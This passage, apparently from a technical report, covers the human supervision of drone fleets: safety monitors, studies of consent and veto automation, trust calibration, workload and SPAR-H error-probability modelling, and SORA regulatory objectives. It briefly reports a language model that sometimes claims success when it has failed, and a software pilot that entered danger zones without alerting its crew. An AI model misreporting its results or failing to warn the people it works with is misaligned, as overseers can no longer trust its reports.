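A drone flying straight at the circle at 20 metres per second starts to slow about 240 metres from the boundary. When several commands satisfy the condition, the monitor picks the one closest to the original:

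minimise |u − û|² subject to the condition on h

Here û is the controller's command and u is the command the monitor sends. If the drone is 100 metres from the boundary and flying at 45 degrees to the line towards the centre, the monitor reduces its speed towards the circle from 14.1 to 9.2 metres per second and leaves its sideways speed unchanged, so the drone slows to about 17 metres per second and turns 12 degrees away from the circle.

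If the monitor steered the drone to keep it within a limit, a supervisor who had ordered a straight flight would see it drift off course for no obvious reason, and might order it back or suspect a fault. The display should therefore show when the monitor is acting and which limit caused it. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested four kinds of software pilot on people with little or no flying experience. Participants were most frustrated with the one that could refuse their requests without explaining why.

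The mathematical guarantee holds only if the drone starts outside the circle, its position is known, and it can brake as the monitor assumes. There must also be a command that the monitor permits. A multicopter avoiding a fixed circle always has one, because it is always permitted to hover. Hovering may not be enough if the zone moves, since the zone can close in on the drone, and an aeroplane can't hover.

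Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. The software pilot had to keep out of circular danger zones around moving enemy ships. In a few sessions with many ships, no command satisfied every limit, and the software flew into the zones without alerting the participants. They had come to rely on the protection, and the aircraft took damage when they did not take over.

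Monitors can also contain ordinary mistakes. Ramos Silva and Burke's server was supposed to send a drone home when its battery fell to 25%, written in the code as 0.25. But one autopilot reported a 77% charge as 77, not 0.77, so the reading would never have fallen low enough to trigger the return. The researchers found and corrected this. An operating organisation should test every automatic rescue by creating the condition meant to trigger it.

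The same approach can limit commands from people. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that treats a spoken or on-screen command as a request, which the drone checks against terrain, other drones and its own flight limits. If the full movement is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe, or refuses the command if no safe version exists. The drone also turns to face the person and interprets "right" as the person's right, which prevents control reversal.

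The right automatic response can depend on the mission. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, discuss a drone that can float and that finds someone who has fallen overboard. A low battery would normally send it home. If no other drone or rescuer is nearby, the software switches off the automatic return, so the drone lands in the water and serves as a beacon. The person in charge can switch the return back on, but only if the display shows that it is off.

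### How much the agent should decide

A supervisor can let an agent act alone, approve its choices, or take its advice. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared these arrangements in a study of 41 people, each overseeing four simulated drones that searched for soldiers. The software found the soldiers in every condition, but the conditions differed in who labelled each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each five-minute mission, the person chose a safe route for a convoy.

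| Arrangement | What the person did | Targets correct | Workload score | Wrong route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Labelled every target | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | Labelled every target after seeing a suggestion | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | Confirmed or changed a label already filled in | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | Could review labels after the software had filed them | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

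Consent and veto led to significantly better accuracy and lower workload than the other two arrangements, and did not differ significantly from each other. A filled-in answer saved work, much as NASA's preloaded manoeuvres saved pilots several seconds, but advice saved almost none because people still had to judge the picture and enter a label.

The difference between consent and veto appeared when the software was wrong. It mislabelled two targets in each mission, and more of these errors went uncorrected under veto than under any other arrangement. This may be automation bias, but people also had no reason to open a finished item under veto. Too few people chose a wrong route for those counts to show much.

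Rebensky and colleagues report that the software missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 it found, so it would have correctly identified 22 of the 26 by itself, or 85%. If the scores count the same targets, the best supervision arrangement added only about four percentage points.

The study provides little evidence about trust, although the researchers measured it. They excluded six people because their trust ratings, or the number of pictures they took themselves, were far from the average, which removed those who trusted the software unusually much or unusually little. The remaining participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between arrangements. These participants were mostly novices, and five minutes is too short for the kind of complacency that builds up over months.

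For the delivery service, consent looks like the better choice for decisions that can wait. If confirming a suggested landing spot takes 10 seconds instead of 30, the 60 requests an hour take 10 minutes instead of 30. Veto suits escapes from traffic, because there is no time for approval.

### Trust that is too high or too low

Trust is well calibrated when a person relies on an agent where it is reliable and checks it where it is not. This is harder to learn from an accurate agent than from an inaccurate one. At 92% accuracy, an agent handling 60 requests an hour would make about five mistakes an hour, and the supervisor would soon learn to check. At 99.9%, it would make about one every 17 hours, so a supervisor could work two full shifts without seeing a mistake.

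In the experiment with enemy ships, participants sat in a mock aircraft cabin and identified ships while software flew. One version of the software followed a search pattern and relied on the person to steer around danger, while the second avoided danger by itself. With many fast-moving ships, the second version took less damage and produced more consistent results, though missions took longer. But only 44.4% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation when they used this version, compared with 70.3% when they had to steer around danger themselves.

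The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person answered one question per session and the published example questions differ between versions. In the busy sessions, the example for the simple version asks how many red targets appeared, while the one for the avoiding version asks which quarter of the map had the fewest ships. The drop may only reflect a harder second question.

The two papers on this simulator probably describe the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The percentages reported in one correspond to 19 and 12 out of 27 people, and the other had 27 participants. The latter also reports that awareness in busy sessions was highest when the software suggested search plans and the person accepted or rejected them. This fits Rebensky and colleagues' finding that people catch more mistakes when they have to take part in the decision.

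People also trusted the software too little. Most participants said that in real life they would not rely on it for precise flying close to enemy ships, although in the busy sessions it usually avoided damage better than people did. Those who had seen its avoidance fail trusted it less afterwards, and Agbeyibor and colleagues regard this lower trust as better calibrated. Learning from such failures is expensive with real aircraft, so supervisors should first see an agent's typical failures in a simulator.

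Experience does not always make crews better at handling failures. The group that studied the synthetic pilot later ran an experiment in which a hidden researcher played the software pilot over ten missions. Crews got better at overcoming failures of ordinary automation but worse at overcoming failures of the supposed software pilot. They coped poorly with simulated cyberattacks throughout. Practising with an agent that works normally may not prepare people for times when it behaves strangely.

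### Moving tasks between person and machine

Dynamic function allocation moves tasks between person and software during the shift, whereas a fixed arrangement gives a tired supervisor as much work as a fresh one. In *Building Safer Drone Operations*, Ley and Carnaroli (2026) describe a November 2025 study in the *International Journal of Industrial Ergonomics* that applied this method to people supervising drones. The system estimates the person's fatigue and the danger of the flight. Software takes over more of the routine monitoring when the person is tired or overloaded, and returns control when the person is fresh and the situation is complex.

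An allocation system has to measure the person's state correctly. Agbeyibor and colleagues recorded heart rate variability, a common indicator of mental effort, while people worked in easy and hard sessions. Participants reported significantly more mental effort, time pressure and frustration in the hard sessions, but their heart data showed no clear difference. An allocation system that relied on heart rate variability would have left them without help. Brain activity and eye movements worked better as measures in a small study by Planke and colleagues.

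Shifting tasks between a supervisor and software can also force the supervisor to take over at a bad time. If the software handles routine work while the supervisor is tired and returns it when the flight becomes complicated, the supervisor must make the hardest decisions while knowing the least about what the drones have been doing. A system that switches too readily could also pass the same task back and forth every few minutes.

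Queue length is a simpler trigger than any measurement of the supervisor's body, because the computer already has that number. Suppose the weather front sends all 20 delivery drones to the supervisor at once, and 15 of them have an approved landing spot nearby. If a rule allows software to land those 15 whenever more than five requests are waiting, the supervisor has five decisions left, which take two and a half minutes instead of ten. The operating organisation can test this rule, and the supervisor can learn it, before any drone flies.

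In Agrawal and colleagues' design, a person can change each drone's permissions during the mission, such as permission to track a possible victim without asking. The person might grant this permission to a drone that has identified people accurately, and withdraw it in weather that the vision software was not trained for. This keeps the person in charge of how work is divided between human and drone, but gives them one more task.

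### Tool or teammate

Many researchers call such an agent a teammate. The word is useful because it draws attention to coordination, and the synthetic pilot could fly well and still coordinate poorly. An agent that shares work with people should offer important information unprompted, announce what it is about to do, and report its failures. Designers who think of the agent only as a tool may overlook these requirements.

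The word "teammate" also raises expectations. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite research showing that people expect more of an AI when they treat it as a teammate than as a tool. Two of their participants arrived expecting a highly intelligent partner and interpreted the aircraft's movements as hints or as steps towards goals of its own. The software had no such abilities. A supervisor who makes the same mistake might see a drone turn away from a geofence and conclude that the agent has noticed something important, when a monitor has only enforced a speed limit.

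Unlike software, a human teammate in a drone crew can also explain a decision after an accident, lose a licence and accept responsibility. Giving reasons does not make either the belief-and-goal agent or the language model accountable. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an "untrusted commander" whose orders must all pass the server's checks. A good crew treats a colleague very differently, but this approach suits a program that sometimes reports success when it has failed.

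For safety, it is better to treat the agent as a tool with limited authority, even if designers borrow good ideas from teamwork. Hately described two people who confused their roles, but they could ask each other who was in charge. A supervisor may not be able to ask an agent, so the screen should show which drones the agent is handling at any moment.

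## Putting a number on human failure

Before an aviation authority lets one supervisor and some software agents run 20 drones, it will want to know how often they will lose control of one. Test flights can show how often the software needs help. It is much harder to find out how often the supervisor will fail to give that help, because few people have done the job for long. Analysts therefore estimate this from computer models of the work, error probabilities borrowed from the nuclear industry, and trials with people.

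### Modelling the supervisor's work

IMPRINT, a program from the US Army Research Laboratory, simulates people doing a job. The analyst splits the job into small tasks and enters how long each one takes, what order they come in, how many people share them and how much mental effort each needs. The analyst can also add stressors such as heat, noise or lack of sleep, which change how quickly and accurately the simulated person works. IMPRINT then predicts how long the mission takes, whether it succeeds, and the person's workload at each moment.

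ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes project A26, in which FAA-funded university researchers used IMPRINT to model drone supervisors. One simulated supervisor watched up to 100 delivery drones, and another ran a team of up to 11, some of which dropped fire-starting spheres along a ridge for a controlled burn.

IMPRINT normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, which the researchers thought unrealistic. They found no suitable data on people supervising more than about 10 to 15 drones, so they used a curve from research on visual search, in which each extra object adds less work than the one before. Because they built this relationship between fleet size and workload into the model, its output can't confirm it.

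In 8,875 simulated shifts of routine deliveries, workload rose with the number of drones and with the number launched at once, but most of the effects were small. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference. The simulated supervisor in those runs never got tired, so this result doesn't show that long shifts are safe.

The researchers also simulated a lost link, a mid-air collision and an emergency that closed part of the airspace. Workload depended mostly on the procedure. It rose only slightly for supervisors who handed the affected drones to a colleague dedicated to emergencies, and rose more for those who dealt with a lost link or collision themselves. Workload fell when the airspace closed, because drones on the ground no longer needed watching, so a workload score can evidently drop during one of the most dangerous parts of a shift.

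SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness) is a fatigue model that works with IMPRINT. It predicts how well someone performs from their sleep over the past four nights and their body clock. In the A26 simulations, less sleep barely changed workload in either job. It did make activities take longer in the fire-starting job, where the researchers also examined activity times. They had expected a larger effect on workload, but workload was the wrong measure because SAFTE models fatigue mainly by slowing people down.

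In the earlier example of a drone and a light aircraft on crossing paths, the average pilot had 4.3 seconds to spare when the sensor detected the aircraft at 1.5 km. If lack of sleep made that pilot take 50% longer to respond, almost none of that time would be left. ASSURE adds that SAFTE leaves out other causes of fatigue, such as long shifts and extreme working conditions.

The researchers also could not get IMPRINT to represent multitasking properly, so their simulated delivery supervisor finished every task an emergency required before going back to watching the other drones. They did not model several emergencies at once, one problem setting off another, or the mistakes people make while catching up on a backlog. A weather front that makes all 20 drones call for attention at once would involve all of these.

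A26 originally included an experiment with real people, but the team dropped it in 2021 and expanded the modelling. The researchers say all the results must be verified in studies with real people. Two cases suggest that such models can be far off. A26 predicted frequent overload with only four fire-starting drones, which the researchers, based on field experience, thought was too high. In the later Wing experiment, predicted workload was about three times what the sensors measured.

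The researchers suggest using the models to decide which variables future experiments can leave out. That is sensible for variables the models represent well, but the simulated supervisor never tires, so it would be a mistake to drop shift length based on the models' results.

### From a task to an error probability

Human reliability analysis tries to estimate directly the probability that a person will fail at a given task, called the human error probability. Even a perfect workload model would not provide this. Most methods of human reliability analysis come from nuclear power. One of the simplest is SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* (Blackman, Gertman and Boring, 2008) explains how it works.

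The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis, meaning working out what is wrong and what to do, or action, meaning carrying out a known step. Diagnosis has a base error probability of 1 in 100 and action 1 in 1,000. The analyst then rates eight factors, each with a multiplier:

error probability = base probability × the eight multipliers

Suppose several alarms sound at once at the delivery desk, late in a long night shift. One comes from a drone without enough battery to get home. The supervisor has to identify that drone and order it to land.

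| Factor | Situation at the desk | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Enough for an average supervisor | 1 |
| Stress | High, with several unexpected alarms at once | 2 |
| Complexity | One fault, few variables | 1 |
| Experience and training | More than six months | 1 |
| Procedures | Available and usable | 1 |
| Interface | Adequate | 1 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded by long hours | 5 |
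| Work processes | Ordinary | 1 |

The diagnosis fails with probability 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10 and the action with probability 0.001 × 2 × 5 = 0.01, so the supervisor fails about 11% of the time. A rested supervisor would fail about 2% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the ratings. If the station used one alarm tone for every fault, as the one at Nogales did, an analyst might rate the interface as poor. The method's 2005 worksheets multiply by 10 for this, although Blackman and colleagues print 20. With a multiplier of 10, the diagnosis would fail with a probability of 1.0, or every time. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors, which stops the answer from reaching 1:

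corrected probability = base × M / (base × (M − 1) + 1)

Here M is the product of the multipliers, in this case 100, and the corrected probability is 0.50.

*Implications of Pilot Reliability on the Probability of Unmanned Aircraft Crashes* (Perz, 2023) applies HEART, a similar method from 1985, to a hypothetical drone pilot, in a form that has no such correction to keep probabilities from exceeding 1. The pilot had about four hours' experience on one camera drone and was about to film wildlife with a different model. Six of the pilot's eight tasks had a calculated error probability above 1, which is impossible. The highest was 9.48, for a test flight. Perz treats these values as certainty that the pilot will make errors. With the familiar drone, the calculated chance of completing all eight tasks without error was 93%. The advice to practise on the new drone first is sound, but it doesn't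 depend on this calculation.

### Where the multipliers come from

SPAR-H avoids absurd answers, but much of its evidence is old and comes from a very different workplace. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced many of SPAR-H's values to THERP, a handbook of error rates for nuclear plant staff. The base probability for diagnosis is THERP's figure for a control room team that has 30 minutes to work out what has gone wrong. SPAR-H's figure is ten times as high for a team that has 20 minutes, and SPAR-H treats failure as certain in the first minute.

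A drone supervisor often has less than a minute to make a decision. SPAR-H allows for this by comparing the time available with the time the task needs, so 30 seconds can count as enough for a 20-second decision. That seems reasonable, but the base error rate doesn't come from decisions that fast or from one person working alone.

Where THERP had no suitable figure, the developers used expert judgment. For fitness for duty, they found little evidence to separate one level of impairment from another, and in 1995 they chose a cautious multiplier of 25 for anyone unfit. The current version uses 5 for degraded fitness. This multiplier has the largest effect on the estimate in the night-shift example, and it is among the least well supported. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply.

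### How far analysts agree

The best test of these methods used a nuclear plant simulator. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that nine teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at particular tasks. Two teams used SPAR-H, and two teams used each of three other methods. Four crews of five licensed operators from a US plant then worked through the scenarios.

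All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the two easier ones. Most analysis teams had ranked the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty. Estimates from teams using the same method were mostly within a factor of ten of each other, though the SPAR-H teams agreed less well than the rest. Many teams underestimated the probability of failure on the hardest task, and estimates for the easiest one varied widely.

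A tenfold difference between estimates is large for a safety case. If one team put the night-shift supervisor's failure rate at 3% and another at 30%, a regulator could hardly know whether to approve the service. Drone analysts would probably disagree more than the nuclear teams, who could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors, and some of whom had taken part in an earlier study. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the gap between predictions and results in earlier work as close to three digits, which presumably means a factor of nearly 1,000.

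Liao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague guidance, which leaves analysts to decide how to apply a method. The factors also overlap. In the night-shift example, one analyst might count the simultaneous alarms as stress, while another watching the same supervisor counts them as stress and complexity. The first analyst's diagnosis figure would be 10%, and the second's would be 17% after the correction.

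Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exploring a move from SPAR-H to a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, for some of its risk assessments. An aviation authority could reasonably use SPAR-H to compare two display designs, but it should not accept the 11% figure as a measurement.

### The risk sum

A human failure rate becomes useful when it is combined with the rate at which the automation needs help. Suppose each drone's automation needs rescuing once per 1,000 flight hours, and the supervisor fails at one rescue in ten:

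loss of control = 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per flight hour

A fleet of 20 drones flies 20 hours for every hour the supervisor works. The supervisor therefore has to rescue a drone about once every 50 working hours and loses control of one about once every 500, or about four times a year for someone who works 2,000 hours. These rescues are separate from the 60 ordinary requests an hour, where a slow answer usually causes only a delay. Losing control doesn't always hurt anyone, so a full risk assessment also covers where the drone comes down.

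The rescue rate is uncertain too. Industry experts told the A26 team that a delivery drone would meet unexpected events about once a week and handle most of them by itself, but ASSURE found no data on how often such events happen in practice.

Accident statistics can't supply the human failure rate either. According to the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, human error caused over 30% of the loss-of-control events that approved drone organisations reported in 2021. That figure doesn't show how often people fail when they have to act, which is the rate the risk calculation requires.

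### When person and software fail together

The multiplication assumes that the supervisor is just as likely to succeed whatever went wrong with the automation. This assumption, called independence, is the weakest part of the sum. Suppose that 5% of automation failures deceive the person as well. A battery sensor might freeze at 60%, for example, so that the autopilot flies on and the supervisor's screen shows nothing unusual. The supervisor fails in all of those cases and in 10% of the rest:

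human failure rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

Control is then lost once every 6,900 flight hours instead of every 10,000. Dependence also limits how much the company can gain from better training. Without dependence, cutting the supervisor's own failure rate from 10% to 1% would reduce losses to a tenth. With 5% dependence, the same improvement would only reduce the overall failure rate to 6%, and even a perfect supervisor could not bring it below 5%.

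THERP has standard formulas for dependence between successive human tasks, and its "low dependence" formula gives exactly this 14.5%. Applying the same formulas to a person and a machine shows how quickly the benefit of a better supervisor disappears.

| Dependence | Share of failures that defeat both | Hours per loss, supervisor fails 10% | Hours per loss, supervisor fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
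| None | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Low | 1 in 20 | 6,900 | 16,800 |
| Moderate | 1 in 7 | 4,400 | 6,600 |
| High | 1 in 2 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Nobody has measured which row a delivery service belongs in. The person and the software often share sensors, a link and a display, so the "none" row is the least plausible. A second supervisor who saw the same frozen battery reading would help as little as the extra people did in the Watchkeeper accident. A separate source of information, such as an independent voltage sensor or an estimate of battery use from the distance flown, could help more.

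Failures can also coincide because of timing. Suppose one rescue in five comes during bad weather, when the supervisor is overloaded and fails half the time, compared with 10% of the time in calm weather. The overall failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%, even without misleading sensor data. Trials in calm weather would show only 10%. The A26 models left out this kind of cascade.

Dependence is also hard to observe directly. If failures come once per 1,000 flight hours and one in 20 misleads both the software and the supervisor, the company will see a shared failure about once in 20,000 hours. It would be quicker to feed false readings into a simulator and check whether the supervisor has any way to detect them.

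### How many trials are enough

A company can measure its supervisors' failure rate by staging rescues in a simulator. It has to define success beforehand, for instance as ordering a safe landing within 60 seconds. If a supervisor fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 10%, the chance of 29 successes in a row is 4.7%. If 29 staged rescues all succeed, either the failure rate is below 10% or the company had luck that comes less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that the trials support a rate below 10% with 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. If supervisors do fail in some trials, the numbers rise:

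| Failures seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 10% | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Three failures in 30 trials would look like a 10% failure rate, but they support only the claim that the true rate is below about 24%. The nuclear study had even less data. When all four crews succeed at a task, the result supports only a failure rate below 53%. The study could therefore test whether analysts ranked the tasks correctly, but not whether the low failure rates they predicted were accurate.

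The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Similarly, after T flight hours without a loss of control, the rate is below about 3/T per hour. Supporting a rate of one loss per 10,000 hours therefore takes 30,000 flight hours without a loss, or 1,500 hours at a desk controlling 20 drones at once.

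A company could support the same claim with a tenth of the flying by combining two tests. It could fly 3,000 hours in which the automation never needs rescuing, which supports a rescue rate below one per 1,000 hours, then complete 29 rescues in a simulator without a failure, which supports a failure rate below one in ten. Multiplying the two limits gives one loss per 10,000 hours, but because either limit could be wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. This method also assumes again that human and machine failures are independent. Staged rescues include only the failures the test designers thought of, so they can miss ones that deceive both person and machine, which long test flights would include.

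The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent, and repeated trials with the same person are not. In NASA's alerting experiment, two pilots made most of their group's badly chosen manoeuvres. If one supervisor in 20 is especially likely to fail, a study of ten people has a 60% chance of including no such supervisor, however many rescues each person attempts. People also stop being surprised after the first few staged failures. The strongest version of the test would therefore surprise 29 different supervisors once each.

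### Alert volunteers and the night shift

Most existing studies fall well short of that. The A26 team reviewed about 100 papers on people supervising several vehicles and found no field study that resembled real operations. The participants generally had no drone certificate or piloting experience. Most simulators lacked realistic flight behaviour, and very few studies counted outcomes such as collisions or lost drones.

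These weaknesses can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. Novices may do worse than professional supervisors, which would make it too high. Volunteers who know that something will go wrong within the hour are likely to do better than a professional in the sixth hour of a quiet night, which would make it too low. The soldiers in the Army vigilance study missed more than twice as many slow-rate events after half an hour as in the first 15 minutes, so a short test can understate the failure rate by more than half. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

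To show that tired supervisors fail less than 10% of the time, a company could test them directly, which would take 29 trials without a failure. The trials would have to take place at four in the morning, after several nights of work. The company could instead test rested supervisors and multiply their failure rate to account for fatigue. With SPAR-H's multiplier of 5, it would have to show a rate below 2% for rested supervisors, which takes 149 trials without a failure, and the result would depend on a multiplier with little evidence behind it.

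A company could also insert simulated failures into real shifts, much as airport security software adds fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The simulated failures would test supervisors when they don't expect it. But they must never hide a real emergency, and supervisors might start assuming that any strange alert is a test.

### Whether body sensors can serve as evidence

If sensors could measure workload reliably, a company might be able to show that its supervisors are never overloaded, and so avoid staging so many failures. The results so far don't support this. Sarmento, Rehder and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human Performance in the Operation of a UAV*, had 24 volunteers search for people along a simulated river in the Amazon. Each volunteer did two flights, under two of three arrangements: working only the camera while a colleague piloted the drone, doing both jobs with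 the normal controls, or doing both by voice command. Electrodes recorded their heartbeat during the flights.

On the first flight, heart rate and heart rate variability ranked the arrangements differently. On the second, both indicated that doing both jobs through the normal controls was hardest and doing both by voice was easiest. Oddly, people who did two jobs by voice seemed less loaded than people who had a pilot to do one of them. The volunteers' own workload ratings, given on a scale of 1 to 5 during the flight, showed no effect of the arrangement. Sarmento and colleagues suspect that the volunteers needed more training, but heart data were also inconclusive in Agbeyibor and colleagues' simulator.

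Even a perfect workload sensor would miss some failures, because a person can fail with plenty of capacity to spare, as most of the Wing pilots did when the first bad weather report appeared. Sensors are more useful for checking whether a trial is realistic. If supervisors' eye movements and heart rates in the simulator are very different from those on a real night shift, the trial has probably missed something.

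### The case against error probabilities

Some safety researchers reject these numbers. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for finding unsafe control actions and their causes without assigning probabilities to them. Erik Hollnagel devised a human reliability method himself but later argued that successes and failures arise from the same everyday adjustments people make to get work done.

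Opponents of quantifying human error have several good arguments. An error probability makes failure look like a property of the person, when much of it comes from the equipment. Giving the Nogales pilot a 10% chance of error would not have shown anyone that the lever needed changing. People also learn, so a supervisor who has had a near miss will work differently the next day, and there may be no fixed rate to measure. The risk sum leaves out rescues from problems nobody listed, such as the Altair crew's engine restart. A calculation like Perz's can also give an impossible number to two decimal places. Blackman and colleagues themselves note that critics fault the field for not tying its methods to basic principles of human behaviour.

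But without probabilities, it is hard to choose among remedies. Besides running simulations, A26 listed the ways a supervisor could fail, grouped them into six classes of hazard, and matched them with nine kinds of remedy, including better displays, training and more capable drones. It did not estimate how likely any failure was. All nine remedies might help with all six classes, and A26 could not recommend one over another at the level of these classes. A company with a limited budget needs to know which failures happen most to decide which remedies to pay for.

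An authority that allows one person to supervise 20 drones also accepts some rate of failure, whether or not anyone writes it down. Writing it down lets other people check it. The critics are right that human nature doesn't fix this rate. A company should treat it as a test result for one control desk, one version of the software and one pattern of shifts. If the company changes the alarm sounds, it should run the trials again.

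## What regulators require of the people and the interface

European regulators state the rate of harm they accept for a whole operation, but they don't specify the person's share of it. They use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for medium-risk flights developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The EU's current version, SORA 2.5, is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. The method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which JARUS chose so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. A separate target covers mid-air collisions.

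The target is set per flight hour, so the number of deaths it allows grows with the fleet. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year with 20 drones in the air oversees 40,000 flight hours, for which the target allows 0.04 deaths, or one every 25 years. A company with 100 such supervisors could cause nearly four deaths a year and still meet the target.

### From risk to a SAIL

A crash in a field is less likely to kill someone than a crash in a street, so the acceptable rate of losing control depends on where the drone flies:

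deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × deaths per loss of control

SORA expresses the result as a SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), a score from I to VI. The higher the SAIL, the less often the operation is allowed to lose control of a drone.

The operating organisation first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. It can lower the class with safeguards, such as a parachute. It then works out an air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. A table gives the SAIL for each combination of the two classes. If the final ground risk class is above 7, the flight falls outside SORA and belongs in the EU's highest-risk category.

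If each of the delivery service's drones is 1.5 metres across and cannot exceed 35 metres per second, the ground risk table in the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* gives a ground risk class of 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The company can subtract one if a falling drone would not break through a roof. Class 5 gives SAIL IV, or SAIL VI in the busiest airspace. Over villages with up to 500 people per square kilometre, the same drone gets SAIL III where crewed aircraft are rare and SAIL IV where they are more common.

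Neither risk class depends on how many drones each person supervises. The delivery service would have the same SAIL whether each supervisor had two drones or 200.

The SAIL determines how strictly the organisation must meet 17 operational safety objectives, or OSOs. They are numbered up to #24 because the latest version dropped or merged seven. Each objective can apply at low, medium or high robustness, which combines how good a safeguard is with how well the organisation can prove it. The lower of the two sets the rating, so an excellent safeguard with poor evidence is rated low. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes the proof each level needs. For low robustness, a declaration is enough. For medium, the declaration must refer to evidence, which the authority may examine beforehand. For high, the authority or a third party must check the evidence before the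 flights begin.

The EU and the UK keep the same 17 objectives. Their levels differ only for #04, on building essential components to an airworthiness standard, which EASA sets one step higher at SAIL IV and V. Six objectives bear most directly on the people and their controls:

| Objective | SAIL I | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #09 Crew training | low | low | medium | medium | high | high |
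| #16 Crew coordination | low | low | medium | medium | high | high |
| #17 Crew fitness | low | low | medium | medium | high | high |
| #18 Protection of flight limits | – | – | low | medium | high | high |
| #19 Recovery from human error | – | – | low | medium | medium | high |
| #20 Human factors evaluation | – | low | low | medium | medium | high |

A dash means the organisation need not show compliance. The UK planned to revise its guidance on 1 October 2026, but the UK CAA announced on its *News and updates* page that the changes would not take effect. The summary in Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA* lists no changes to these six objectives.

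### Training, coordination and fitness

Under #09, the crew's training must prepare them for normal, abnormal and emergency situations, including those caused by human error. At SAIL I and II, the organisation declares that it has trained its people. At SAIL III and IV, it must have an up-to-date syllabus and provide competency-based theoretical and practical training. The authority, or a body it appoints, verifies the crew's competencies only at SAIL V and VI.

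Objective #16, on crew coordination, requires the organisation to assign tasks to each crew member and set out how they communicate. From SAIL III, the organisation must also prove that these procedures work, for example in flight tests or a realistic simulation. Such tests have people perform the job, but the objective sets no limit on how often people may fail.

SORA does set a time limit for ground observers who watch for other aircraft. Their warnings should reach the remote pilot in less than 15 seconds. EASA assumes that observers cannot spot traffic more than about 3.7 km away. In the earlier example of a drone and a light aircraft on crossing paths, spotting the aircraft at 3.7 km leaves 69 seconds, so a 15-second delay is tolerable. If the observer first spots it at 2 km, the same delay makes even the average well-warned pilot about 1.5 seconds too late.

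Under OSO #17, crew members must declare themselves fit before they start and report if that changes. From SAIL III, the organisation must also set and log duty and rest times. These limits can miss people who are tired, as with the Predator crews in Nevada. At SAIL V and VI, EASA adds medical checks and a fatigue risk management system to detect tiredness itself. A night-shift supervisor at SAIL IV would therefore be covered only by a fitness declaration and logged duty and rest times.

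### Guarding against the person's mistakes

Objective #18 concerns software that keeps the drone within its safe limits of speed and structural load whatever the pilot does. At SAIL III, a single wrong input in normal conditions must not push the drone past those limits or prevent a timely recovery. From SAIL IV, the protection must also handle several errors and emergencies.

The objective does not apply if the organisation shows that the remote pilot is "not in the loop". This exemption makes sense for a supervisor who can only choose landing spots and routes, because there are no manual controls to misuse. A company that keeps manual control as a backup should keep the protection, because its supervisors would be out of practice when they had to take over.

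Objective #19 covers other mistakes by anyone involved. EASA's examples are a badly loaded payload that could fall off and an antenna mast that someone forgot to extend. Remedies include safety pins, confirmation steps and energy monitoring. The lever-matching mechanism that designers proposed after the Nogales crash is a remedy of this kind.

EASA now limits OSO #19 to equipment design and covers procedures and training under OSO #08 and #09. The UK CAA's approach is similar. Its *OSO 19* deals with systems that detect or recover from errors, while its *OSO 8*, on operating procedures, has its own criterion for human error.

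Regulators require the high level, their strongest evidence, for written procedures from SAIL III but for the interface only at SAIL VI. Yet the pilot at Nogales skipped a written procedure, and a better alarm might still have saved the drone.

### Evaluating the interface

Under #20, somebody has to evaluate whether the interface suits the job. It must present information and controls clearly, and it must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to errors. The method and scope of the evaluation change with the SAIL:

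| SAIL | Method | What the evaluation covers |
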